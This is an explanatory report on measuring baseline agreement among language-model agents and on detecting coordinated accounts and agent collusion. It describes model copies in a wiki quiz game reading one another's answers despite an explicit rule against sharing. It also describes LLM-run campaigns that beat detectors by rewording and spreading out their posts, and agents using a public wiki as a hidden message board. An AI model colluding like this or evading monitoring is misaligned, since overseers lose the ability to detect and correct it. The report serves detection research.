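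The investigator also has to decide what counts as a recommendation. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. According to Search Engine Land, the chance of getting the same list of brands twice was less than 1 in 100. Yet MediaPost reports that one marketing agency appeared in 85 of the 95 answers to a question about consultants. If each of the twenty shoppers only had to include the watch in a list of suggestions, and did so at that rate, fifteen or more would name it about 99% of the time.

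### From choice frequencies to expected agreement

Suppose a model chooses option i with probability pᵢ. Two copies that choose independently pick the same option with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

If reruns choose six of the eight watches with shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and never choose the other two, independent copies should agree 31.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if choices were spread evenly over all eight. For two different models, the investigator multiplies each option's probability under one model by its probability under the other and adds the products.

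Twenty agents form 190 pairs. The fifteen that agree account for 105 of these, and the other five agents could add up to ten more, so observed agreement is between 55% and 61%. That is well above 31.5%, but the pairs overlap, because one agent's choice affects nineteen of them. The gap alone therefore does not tell us how surprising the result is. For that, it is simpler to count the agents that chose the watch. If each does so independently with probability p, the chance that at least fifteen do is the sum, for k from 15 to 20, of

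C(20,k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of twenty.

| Probability that one agent picks the watch | Chance that 15 or more of 20 pick it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | less than 1 in a million billion |
| 0.25 | about 4 in a million |
| 0.45 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 42% |

The same fifteen recommendations are overwhelming evidence against independent choice in the top row and almost no evidence in the bottom one. The values 0.25 and 0.45 are roughly the shares that Allouah and colleagues measured for one watch with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. If ten of the shoppers ran one of these models and ten ran the other, the chance of this result would be about 0.02%, one-thirtieth of the chance if all twenty ran Claude. A mistake about which models the agents run can therefore change the conclusion.

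Too few reruns can also make the estimate unreliable. If the model picks the watch in 25 of 50 runs, the true probability could plausibly be between 0.36 and 0.64, and the chance that fifteen or more copies pick it could be between 0.04% and 22%. With 500 picks in 1,000 runs, the range for that chance narrows to between about 1% and 4%.

Agents that see the same page can agree far more often than an average rate suggests. The 45% for Claude is an average over shuffled layouts. Suppose the model picks the watch with probability 0.8 on half of the layouts and 0.1 on the other half. The average is still 0.45, but if all twenty shoppers saw the same randomly chosen layout, fifteen or more would pick the watch about 40% of the time, compared with 0.6% if each saw a separately shuffled layout. The investigator should therefore rerun the model on the page the agents actually saw.

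A choice that a model never makes alone is especially informative, because the model's own habits are unlikely to explain it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses such choices to measure how far models follow a group. It asks a model the same question many times to find words that the model never gives, then shows it other participants choosing one of those words and checks whether the model now gives that word too. Similarly, it would be suspicious if fifteen shopping agents recommended a watch that their model had not picked once in a thousand solo runs.

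### When the prompt is unknown

Often the investigator knows the model but not what the operator told it. Testing the model with a generic prompt instead can lead to a false accusation. Suppose the model picks the watch with probability 0.45 under a plain request, but the shoppers' operators all use a template that asks for a popular, well-reviewed product. If the template raises the probability to 0.7, the investigator would report a 0.6% chance of independent shoppers agreeing this much, when the true chance is 42%.

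Changes of this size are realistic. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared a model's choices under many prompts and found that the wording could create or remove a preference, and that some prompts led the model to prefer exactly the items that others led it to avoid. Details about the customer also matter. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) measured how far additions to a prompt shifted a model's distribution of choices, on a scale where 0 means no change. A persona shifted it by 0.13, a stated level of education by 0.26 and a stated age by 0.33.

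Even the operator may not know the whole prompt. Parikh asked several models for today's date through the same intermediary. The question used 12 tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) with GPT-4o, but 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Someone between the user and the model was adding a long fixed text to every message, and Parikh could not see what it contained. This text would be missing if an investigator reran the prompt on their own computers instead of through the same service.

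The opposite mistake is to keep trying prompts until one reproduces the agreement. The prompt "Recommend the Fitbit" would always do so, so this method would clear any group of agents, even one that had colluded. A fairer procedure is to list prompts that ordinary operators plausibly use, fix the list before running any of them, and judge the group by the prompt that produces the Fitbit most often. If fifteen recommendations are still improbable under that prompt, either the agents are linked or their operators wrote something unusual, and the investigator would have good reason to demand the actual prompts.

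### Separating habit from the wish to match

A prompt that mentions other agents can change the baseline by giving the model a reason to match them. Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for the similarity that agents show without such a reason. Strategic monoculture is the increase or decrease in similarity that occurs because agents respond to a reward for matching or differing.

Their experiment, described earlier, separates the two by changing only what earns the reward. Subjects are rewarded for any valid answer in the picking arm, for matching another subject in the coordination arm, and for differing from another subject in the divergence arm. They asked each of 16 models 12 open questions, 50 times per arm, and recruited 301 people for comparison.

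| Average agreement | Picking | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies agreed 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, but they already agreed 58% of the time without that reward. The reward added only 14 percentage points, so comparing the 72% with the 14% agreement among people would overstate the effect of coordination. Copies also agreed 27% of the time when agreeing lost them the reward, so agreement is poor evidence that agents were trying to agree. The copies could have agreed less often, since they matched only 12% of the time when asked to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random.

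Which options agents choose can be more informative than how often they agree. Models answered 1 about 6% of the time when they only had to name a positive number, but 79% of the time when they were rewarded for matching. A group that switches from its usual favourite to a more obvious meeting point is probably responding to the prospect of a match.

Averages across models are a poor substitute for a baseline measured on the model in question. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time in the picking arm, 85% when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% or 93% of the time in all three arms. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than in the picking arm (89%).

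The comparison was imperfect because the prompts in the two reward arms told models to "think thoroughly" and the picking prompt did not. Ballestero and colleagues later added the phrase to the picking arm for the 14 of 16 models still available. Agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%, even though the phrase mentions neither the options nor the other player. The models' response to the reward for matching was therefore probably larger than it first appeared, and their response to the reward for differing smaller. Two models had gone out of service before this check, so an investigator who waits too long may be unable to measure a baseline at all.

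Aharon and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Subjects had to pick an option, guess what someone else would pick, or coordinate. The researchers multiplied the agreement rate by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1 however many options there are. Models scored higher than people when they only had to pick, but their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate, and people coordinated clearly better on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help the models, but asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores enough to match or surpass people's. A more capable model is therefore not always better at tacit coordination.

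### Different models, similar answers

Some answers are common to almost all models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave the same one-word requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers. When the request was for a tree, 95% of answers were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When the request was simply to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity". Comparable human data exist for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of those.

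Models that avoid the favourite often agree on the alternative. In the census, when models named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Fifteen agents could therefore pass over the market leader for the same lesser-known watch out of habit, without having been in contact. Word frequency alone does not explain these habits. If models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the favourite would have taken 12% of answers on average, but it took 63%. In openly available models whose training stages Parikh could compare, answers shifted most towards the common ones when developers trained the model on example responses.

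Models also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

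Identical wrong answers, which teachers have long treated as a sign of copying, are much weaker evidence of it among language models, because some wrong options attract almost all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating, for each question, how often all the other models give the same wrong answer as one another, then checking whether a given pair exceeds that rate. After this adjustment, the evidence of a special connection between any two developers' models can be thin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors beyond chance, but one of its comparisons used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

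Shared preferences can reshape a market before its participants have any history to react to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language model agents chose carriers. In every experiment, the agents concentrated on a single carrier on the first day, and limits on the carriers' capacity then spread the business out within days. Agreement that appears before the agents could have observed one another points towards a common cause, while agreement that builds up over time needs a different explanation.

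### From pairs to large groups

Independent habits can also produce more contact as a group grows. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More than Independent*, using a game modelled on an incident in which agents used a public wiki as a message board. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same four-question quiz. The answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training, and each copy's private notes contain only two of the four. The copies share a wiki that has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, every copy can write to one page, then read one page, and must then answer. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's, and does not mention that the other players are copies.

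A copy has a chance to collude whenever its notes do not answer a question. The collusion rate is the share of these chances in which the copy reads the answer on a page where another copy posted it, then answers correctly. Averaged over five models, the rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. At 128 copies, it ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B, which rarely posted its answers, to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

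The copies found one another because they invented the same titles. Half of Qwen3-8B's opening titles repeated the wording of the question. Summing the squared share of each title gives a 30% chance that two copies of Qwen3-8B would choose the same title, and a 64% chance for two copies of Gemma.

That is enough to explain why larger groups collude more. Suppose that each copy holding an answer has posted it under the title another copy looks up with probability π. If h copies hold the answer and act independently, the chance that at least one has posted it there is

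1 − (1 − π)ʰ.

With π = 0.2, this is 20% for one holder and 83% for eight. Tan and colleagues used games with only two copies to estimate such probabilities for each title, how often copies used what they found, and how often they posted made-up answers. The resulting predictions for groups of up to 16 differed from the measured rates by a median of 2 points. Each additional holder was another chance of a match, so the rate could rise in larger groups without any change in how the copies behaved.

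With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. With 128 copies, Gemma reached 93% against a prediction of 79%, and Qwen3-8B reached 87% against 75%. Games with two copies show what stands out to a copy from its prompt and training alone. In a large group, a copy also sees what many others have done, which Tan and colleagues call precedent. To test its effect, they put a real page from a 64-copy game into two-copy games. Among Gemma copies that had read a page before they first held an answer, the share that later posted the answer rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large game. This is good evidence that the page itself caused the change.

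Precedent affected Qwen3-8B differently. In pairs, some copies stopped using the wiki after finding only their own note on a page, while pages in larger groups rarely had so few notes. Tan and colleagues found this explanation after the prediction failed, so it is less certain. For Qwen3-4B, the main reason was that copies favoured values that appeared in several notes. Agreement above the baseline therefore shows that the simple model of independent choice is incomplete, but not what it leaves out.

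Copies may agree slightly more often than independence predicts even without contact. In the first round, copies in the same game chose matching titles more often than predicted, by about 2 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen3-4B. They had not yet read anything on the wiki, so they could not have influenced one another. The most likely cause is that copies in the same game face the same question. With enough data, an excess this small would be statistically significant, and an investigator who looked only at significance would mistake it for a sign of contact.

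In groups with eight copies each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma, the collusion rate was 60%, below the 66% average of the two single-model groups. A Qwen3-8B copy and a Gemma copy would choose the same title only 5% of the time, so copies mostly found pages by other copies of the same model. If shared habits are behind a pattern, agreement should usually be more common within models than between them. Agreement that is just as common between models needs another explanation. However, the developer's name is not a reliable guide to which models share habits. In a fairly small sample, Qwen3-32B's titles matched Gemma's more often than they matched one another.

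The predictions held only when the pairs had the same instructions as the group. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule against sharing. Without the rule, groups of 16 colluded at 55% of opportunities, and the prediction based on pairs without the rule was 58.5%. Hosting may also affect the collusion rate. Under the same rule, Qwen3-32B colluded at 9% of opportunities through a commercial host and 3% on the researchers' own hardware.

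### Why a good fit does not establish innocence

In Tan and colleagues' smaller groups, a model of independent choice predicted the collusion rate almost exactly, even though the copies were breaking an explicit rule. They chose their titles independently, but when a copy read another's answer and used it, its own answer depended on that other copy by the counterfactual criterion. If the page had been blank, it would have had to guess, and it would have been right less than 5% of the time.

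The prediction fitted because the two-copy games already contained collusion. The good fit means that larger groups did what pairs do, with more opportunities. To test whether there was any collusion at all, an investigator would need copies that could not read one another's pages. It is therefore worth checking which forms of contact the baseline allowed before treating a good fit as reassurance.

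A baseline can also include the effect of a hidden operator's instructions. Suppose the watch's maker secretly controls all twenty shopping agents, and its prompt leads each to recommend the watch with probability 0.75. An investigator who obtains that prompt and reruns the model will find that fifteen or more of the twenty agents recommend the watch 62% of the time. The investigator would be right to conclude that the agents didn't need to communicate to agree this often, because the maker had already rigged their recommendations through the prompt.

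## Finding coordinated accounts in activity logs

An investigator has to know which agents to test before rerunning a model. A platform with millions of accounts usually starts without suspects, but it has logs of which account posted, linked to or reposted what, and when. Researchers have developed ways to search these logs for accounts that act together, mostly by studying people and simple bots. Language models make the search harder because they can easily reword a message and because copies of one model behave alike even without coordinating.

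### From logs to a co-action network

Many current methods build on a framework in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). The investigator starts with a guess about how accounts might be working together and picks a behavioural trace, a recorded action that would reveal this coordination. If someone is using many accounts to promote a website, the trace could be links to that site. Other traces include reposts, images, hashtags, changes of username and posting times. The investigator then drops accounts with too little activity to compare and lists the items each remaining account acted on.

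Text usually needs cleaning before it can be used to link accounts. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts on X that repeatedly post the same messages. After they removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters, the most common message accounted for 65.6 million posts. Only 2,327 of those posts had matched exactly before the cleaning.

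Popular items need less weight than obscure ones. Two accounts that share the day's biggest news story have little in common, but two that share the same unknown blog post might be connected. The usual correction is TF-IDF, a formula borrowed from text search. If account a acted on item i a total of f(a,i) times, and n(i) of the N accounts in the data acted on that item at all, its weight is

w(a,i) = f(a,i) × log(N / n(i)).

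An item that every account shared gets a weight of zero. Each account now has a list of weights, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

s(a,b) = Σ w(a,i) w(b,i) / √(Σ w(a,i)² × Σ w(b,i)²),

where each sum runs over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts have no weighted items in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions.

Suppose 1,000 accounts are active on a site, and four of them, A to D, all reposted a news story that 500 accounts reposted. A and B also reposted two reviews of the fitness watch, each of which only ten accounts reposted. B and C reposted a football clip, and D reposted a recipe, each of which 100 accounts reposted. With base-10 logarithms, the news story has a weight of 0.30, each review has a weight of 2, and the clip and the recipe each have a weight of 1.

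For A and B, the products of the weights add up to 0.30² + 2² + 2² = 8.09. A's squared weights also add up to 8.09, and B's add up to 9.09, so the similarity between A and B is 8.09 / √(8.09 × 9.09) = 0.94.

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| B and C | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| A and C | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| A and D | 0.41 | 0.03 |
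| B and D | 0.35 | 0.03 |

B and C look fairly similar without weights, although they share only a popular story and a popular clip. After weighting, only A and B stand out.

These similarities form a co-action network, which links accounts that did similar things. The investigator keeps only the strongest links and looks for clusters. Pacheco and colleagues defined a cluster in the simplest way, as any set of accounts joined by a chain of links, so two accounts at opposite ends of a long chain may have nothing in common. People then review the clusters, since accounts like A and B could belong to two keen runners. Pacheco and colleagues recommend this review because the method cannot show whether a group is malicious, or whether people or software run it.

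Pacheco and colleagues examined tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. They started with 11,669 accounts, dropped those with fewer than ten retweets and kept the strongest 0.5% of links. Of the clusters that remained, one retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets and another retweeted messages against them. They also looked for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies in the same half-hour periods. Their review found promotion schemes, but many of the tweets in the network came from spam and advertising accounts and had nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

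Cosine similarity can overrate the link between accounts with little activity. Two accounts that shared the same obscure post and nothing else get the maximum score of 1. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a measure that researchers use for scientific co-authorship. Each item that two accounts share adds 1/(n − 1) to their score, where n is the number of accounts that acted on it, so the score keeps growing as they share more items. In the example, A and B score 1/499 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22, while B and C score 0.01. The full model also gives more weight to actions that are close in time. It keeps a separate network for each kind of action, which makes it harder for an operator to hide shared hashtags among many random likes.

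### How strong a link has to be

Keeping the strongest 0.5% of links always leaves some links, even if no accounts are coordinating. It is better to compare each link with a null model. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) takes two accounts that acted on the same items and measures the time gap between their actions on each item. For each item, it then redraws the times at random 100 times and counts how often the gap is at least as short as the observed one.

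Whether two accounts look coordinated depends on how the null model redraws the times of their actions. The simplest model spreads actions evenly over the whole period, and a second spreads them only over the time each account was active. A third keeps each account's daily rhythm, so that two accounts don't look suspicious just because both post in the evening. A fourth draws the times from everyone's actions on the same item, which allows for posts that go viral.

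The viral-item model matters a great deal for fans and for people following breaking news. Suppose a band releases a video and 80% of the month's reposts come in the first hour. Two fans who act independently will both repost it in that hour 64% of the time. Under the simplest null model, which spreads reposts evenly over 30 days, the chance would be about 1 in 500,000, so almost any pair of fans would look coordinated. But the viral-item model can also hide real coordination. If a campaign's own accounts supply most of an item's reposts, the investigator ends up comparing those accounts with their own timing.

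Some groups are too small or too careful to find at all. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts the score −ln p, where p is the probability of gaps that short under the null model. Without coordination, this score averages 1. Let μ be the amount by which the average is higher inside a coordinated group of k accounts, out of n in total. In large populations, a search through every possible group of k accounts detects the coordinated one if

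μ > 2√(ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

As a rough guide, detecting a group of four among 1,000 accounts requires a signal strength μ of about 2.7. A group of fifteen requires only about 1.1, so larger groups can be detected from weaker signals. However, checking every group of fifteen is impractical, and faster methods require a stronger signal. Combining four independent traces that each carry the same signal halves the threshold. The calculation assumes that the null model captures every shared influence on the accounts, which is hard to guarantee when the accounts run copies of one model.

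Iannucci and colleagues applied their null models to 26 known influence operations. For most of the traces they used, the choice of null model changed how detectable the operations were in theory. Their search methods also returned groups with significantly dense links even when they missed the real operation, so a dense cluster is weak evidence by itself.

### What the accuracy figures measure

To measure the accuracy of detection methods, researchers need accounts that they already know to be coordinated or not. Most use lists that Twitter published after removing accounts it had linked to state-backed operations. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection. For each campaign, it also includes control accounts that used the same hashtags at about the same time but had no known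 part in the operation.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on 32 of these campaigns, each with an equal number of control accounts. It also tested a network of 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency scams, against 1,140 accounts run by people. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that belonged to the campaign, and recall is the share of the campaign's accounts that the method flagged.

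| Method | Precision, 32 campaigns | Recall, 32 campaigns | Precision, ChatGPT bots | Recall, ChatGPT bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reposts | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.46 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Synchronised activity | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour change | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Half the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so flagging every account would have given a precision of 0.5. The averages for shared reposts are low, but results varied widely between campaigns because the method only works when a campaign relies on reposts. On a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, it scored at least 0.95 for four campaigns and exactly 0 for nine.

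The behaviour-change method turns an account's history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses. It cuts the string wherever the account went quiet and measures how much each stretch differs from the one before. People tend to vary moderately. Some bots hardly vary, and others change abruptly, perhaps because their operator has given them a new purpose. Members of the same campaign tend to vary in similar ways, and the method uses this similarity to find coordinated accounts.

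The classifier judged each account by comparing it with accounts whose labels it already had, including other members of the same campaign, so its results measure how well it can find the remaining members of a partly uncovered campaign. The results also depend on the even split between campaign and control accounts. If only 1% of accounts on a platform belonged to the campaign, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 8%.

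The labels are weak too. A takedown list contains only the operations that the platform found, so a detector that works like the platform's own will score well. An operation that the platform missed may be among the control accounts, where a detector that catches it would be marked wrong. Suspensions can also be hard to interpret. Ichikawa and colleagues counted an account as coordinated if at least half its posts were messages that several accounts had posted and at least one had repeated. X had suspended 96.8% of the 734,173 accounts that met this test, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. But X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions and may have removed many of the accounts for what they were selling, so Ichikawa and colleagues treat the suspensions as supporting evidence and do not calculate an accuracy from them.

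### Crowds that look like campaigns

Ordinary people can produce every pattern described so far. Pacheco and colleagues note that share buttons on news sites generate identical messages, and that members of social movements use the same hashtags to draw attention to their cause. They searched for accounts that had used the same sequence of hashtags on one day in October 2018 and found 32 clusters, the largest with 404 accounts. All 404 had posted through one app, Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf about deaths from gun violence.

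A study of the 2019 Hong Kong protests found three clusters of accounts, 315 accounts in total, that had shared the same images unusually often. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. The method gave no reason to think any cluster was less genuine than the others.

Comparison with ordinary accounts has cast doubt on at least one claim of coordination. Earlier studies had suggested that different governments' influence operations were coordinating with one another. Iannucci and colleagues cite work from 2025 that added ordinary accounts as controls and found no statistical evidence of this.

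Several features have helped to distinguish coordinated campaigns from crowds of people acting independently. Crowds form around popular items, so repeated overlap on obscure ones is more suspicious. Pacheco and colleagues made fewer mistakes when comparing the images that accounts posted if they required each account to have posted more images. They also recommend combining traces, such as the same hashtags in the same order on the same day. Close timing is stronger evidence if it persists after accounting for daily rhythms and viral posts. In most of the campaigns they tested, Ariyarathne and colleagues could distinguish campaign accounts from people discussing the same topics by how their behaviour changed over time.

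A well-organised group of volunteers could share obscure posts within minutes of one another, week after week. Platform rules depend largely on who is behind the accounts, and reviewers need evidence such as payments, login records or a common owner to establish this.

### When language models write the posts

The ChatGPT bots were easy to catch because their operator had changed only the writing. They still amplified one another's posts and were active at different hours from people. Many operators do not even change the text. Ichikawa and colleagues counted about 495 million copied posts between May 2024 and March 2026.

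In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when an operator takes more care. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels. A fifth of the messages were about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts. Each campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and either one or four that pushed a fictional story.

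Each detector's score is the probability that it ranked a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. A search for identical text scored 1 when the campaign copied and pasted its message, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel reworded it. A search for synchronised posting scored at least 0.95 when all channels posted within five minutes, and about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. A search for shared links scored 1 until the campaign stopped using links. An operator with a language model can make all these changes for almost nothing.

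The meaning of the campaign's posts was harder to hide. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a model that converts each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings, even across languages. They counted pairs of posts from different channels that were close in meaning and appeared within six hours of each other, then adjusted for how much each channel posted. This method ranked the campaign channels almost perfectly whenever they pushed their story four times a day, even if half wrote in Russian and half in English.

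The detector missed quieter campaigns, in which each channel posted a vague version of the story once a day. It still scored 0.94 when the posts were reworded and 0.87 when each channel wrote in its own voice, but on average no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The rest were real channels whose posts resembled one another.

Lowering the detector's threshold caught more of the campaign but also flagged more real channels, with error rates that varied widely by political group. At a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the quiet campaign in which each channel had its own voice, the detector wrongly flagged 17% of real channels. It flagged 29% of the channels that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups are small, so the exact figures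 are uncertain. The most likely explanation is that aggregators relay the same news agencies and state-aligned outlets repeat one another.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced most of the real channels with 100 agents, all running the same Qwen model. They built the agents from the posting histories of real channels and let them react to real news from official sources. Against this background, the detector that had been almost perfect scored about 0.6. Some of the decline came from the campaign channels publishing more cover posts, but the main reason was that the ordinary agents already sounded alike. By the detector's measure, a typical agent channel was about 40 times more similar to the others than a typical real channel was.

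As language models write more of their content, platforms may face the same difficulty. In the earlier measurements of baseline agreement, copies of a model agreed far more often than people did, so people make a poor control group for agents. If the fifteen shopping agents also posted reviews of the watch, a detector calibrated on human customers would probably flag them as a campaign. A fairer control group would be other agents that run the same models and review similar products.

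Ordinary agents can also come to resemble campaign members by reading the campaign's posts. When some of the ordinary agents in the simulation followed campaign channels, 10 to 15 agents per run began writing posts that restated the campaign's story. None did so when the campaign's posts never appeared in their feeds. The detector later wrongly flagged several of these agents as coordinated. They had been persuaded by the campaign without joining it, a distinction that could not be drawn from the similarity of their posts.

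### Agents with a common goal

An operator can also give several agents the same goal and let them choose the tactics. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign.

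The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the ten campaign agents knew their goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results and proposed strategies every five rounds, and another agent combined the proposals into a common plan. Orlando and colleagues ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds.

| | Goal only | Known teammates | Common plan | Ordinary agents |
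|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Share of possible links among the ten that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% | – |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of text | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Knowing their teammates led the agents to support one another more and write each other more positive comments. The common plan added little to this, though it made their reposts more alike. Ordinary agents also reposted the campaign's posts more, an average of 0.75 times each in the first condition, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third.

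Orlando and colleagues conclude that just revealing who shares a goal can produce almost as much coordination as collective planning. But revealing the names may not explain the whole effect, because according to the paper's appendix, the prompt in that condition also explicitly told agents to coordinate. The study used only one model, and a group of ten agents left little room for the links between them to become denser.

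The first condition is the most informative for an investigator. The ten agents did not know of one another, yet their text was already far more similar than that of ordinary agents, and their reposts were more than twice as similar. Most of the difference a detector would pick up came from the shared instruction. A co-action network would probably flag the ten in all three conditions without showing whether they had a plan. A platform looking for a hidden operator would be right to investigate them, but the similarity alone would not show that the agents had organised themselves.

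### Human direction on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of the behaviour on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that many observers mistook for spontaneous. Within days of the site's launch in January 2026, agents there seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, claimed consciousness and declared their hostility to humanity.

The small number of human owners was one good reason for suspicion. Investigators also found a security flaw that let people post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

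Li looked for human direction in the timing of posts. The software behind the agents normally wakes each one at regular intervals of at least four hours to read the site and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post disrupts this schedule. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, and took values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. This reverses the usual rule on human platforms, where very regular posting is suspicious.

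Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to classify, 27% looked autonomous, 37% had irregular timing that suggested human direction, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six viral themes to the first agent to post about each. Three of those agents had irregular timing, one was in the middle range, and two had posted too little to classify. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because four classifiable agents picked at random would include at least three with irregular timing about 14% of the time.

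A security breach then took the site offline for 44 hours, and people had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. Li treats this as confirmation of the timing test, but the outage could have made regular agents look irregular. If the calculation included the outage, an agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.5, well inside the range for human prompting. Li also did not know any agent's true status, and an agent that answers mentions as they arrive may post irregularly without human help.

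Before the breach, 17% of Moltbook posts used the phrase "my human" to refer to an agent's owner. The site's standard instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Thousands of agents had received this same prompt, which is enough to explain the shared phrase without any contact between them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interaction between agents on Moltbook did not lead them to converge.

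The logs also contained a much clearer case of coordination. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the site's total, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They typically commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, so a shared interest in new posts would not easily explain such short gaps. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script.

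A search that averaged activity over several weeks could miss such a burst. *MoltGraph* (2026) followed 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days and found that 98% of the coordination episodes it identified lasted less than a day. Breaking news also produces short bursts, so a null model that allows for viral posts matters even more when investigators use shorter time windows. The site's ownership records could settle the case of the four accounts more directly by showing whether they belonged to the same person.

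## Testing for coordination in the 2026 wiki case

Researchers can rarely check a statistical test for coordination against a case where they know the answer. One exception arose in 2026 on a German wiki, where AI agents wrote openly about helping one another. The first statistical analysis of the wiki's logs seemed to show strong evidence of coordination, but only because of a programming error. After the analyst corrected the error, the same kind of test produced evidence against coordination.

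### What the agents did

DSEWiki is a site for German-speaking software developers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, agents that called themselves OpenAI models began posting there. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who publish as the Nightingale Collective, pieced the events together from the wiki's edit history and estimated that the agents had left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

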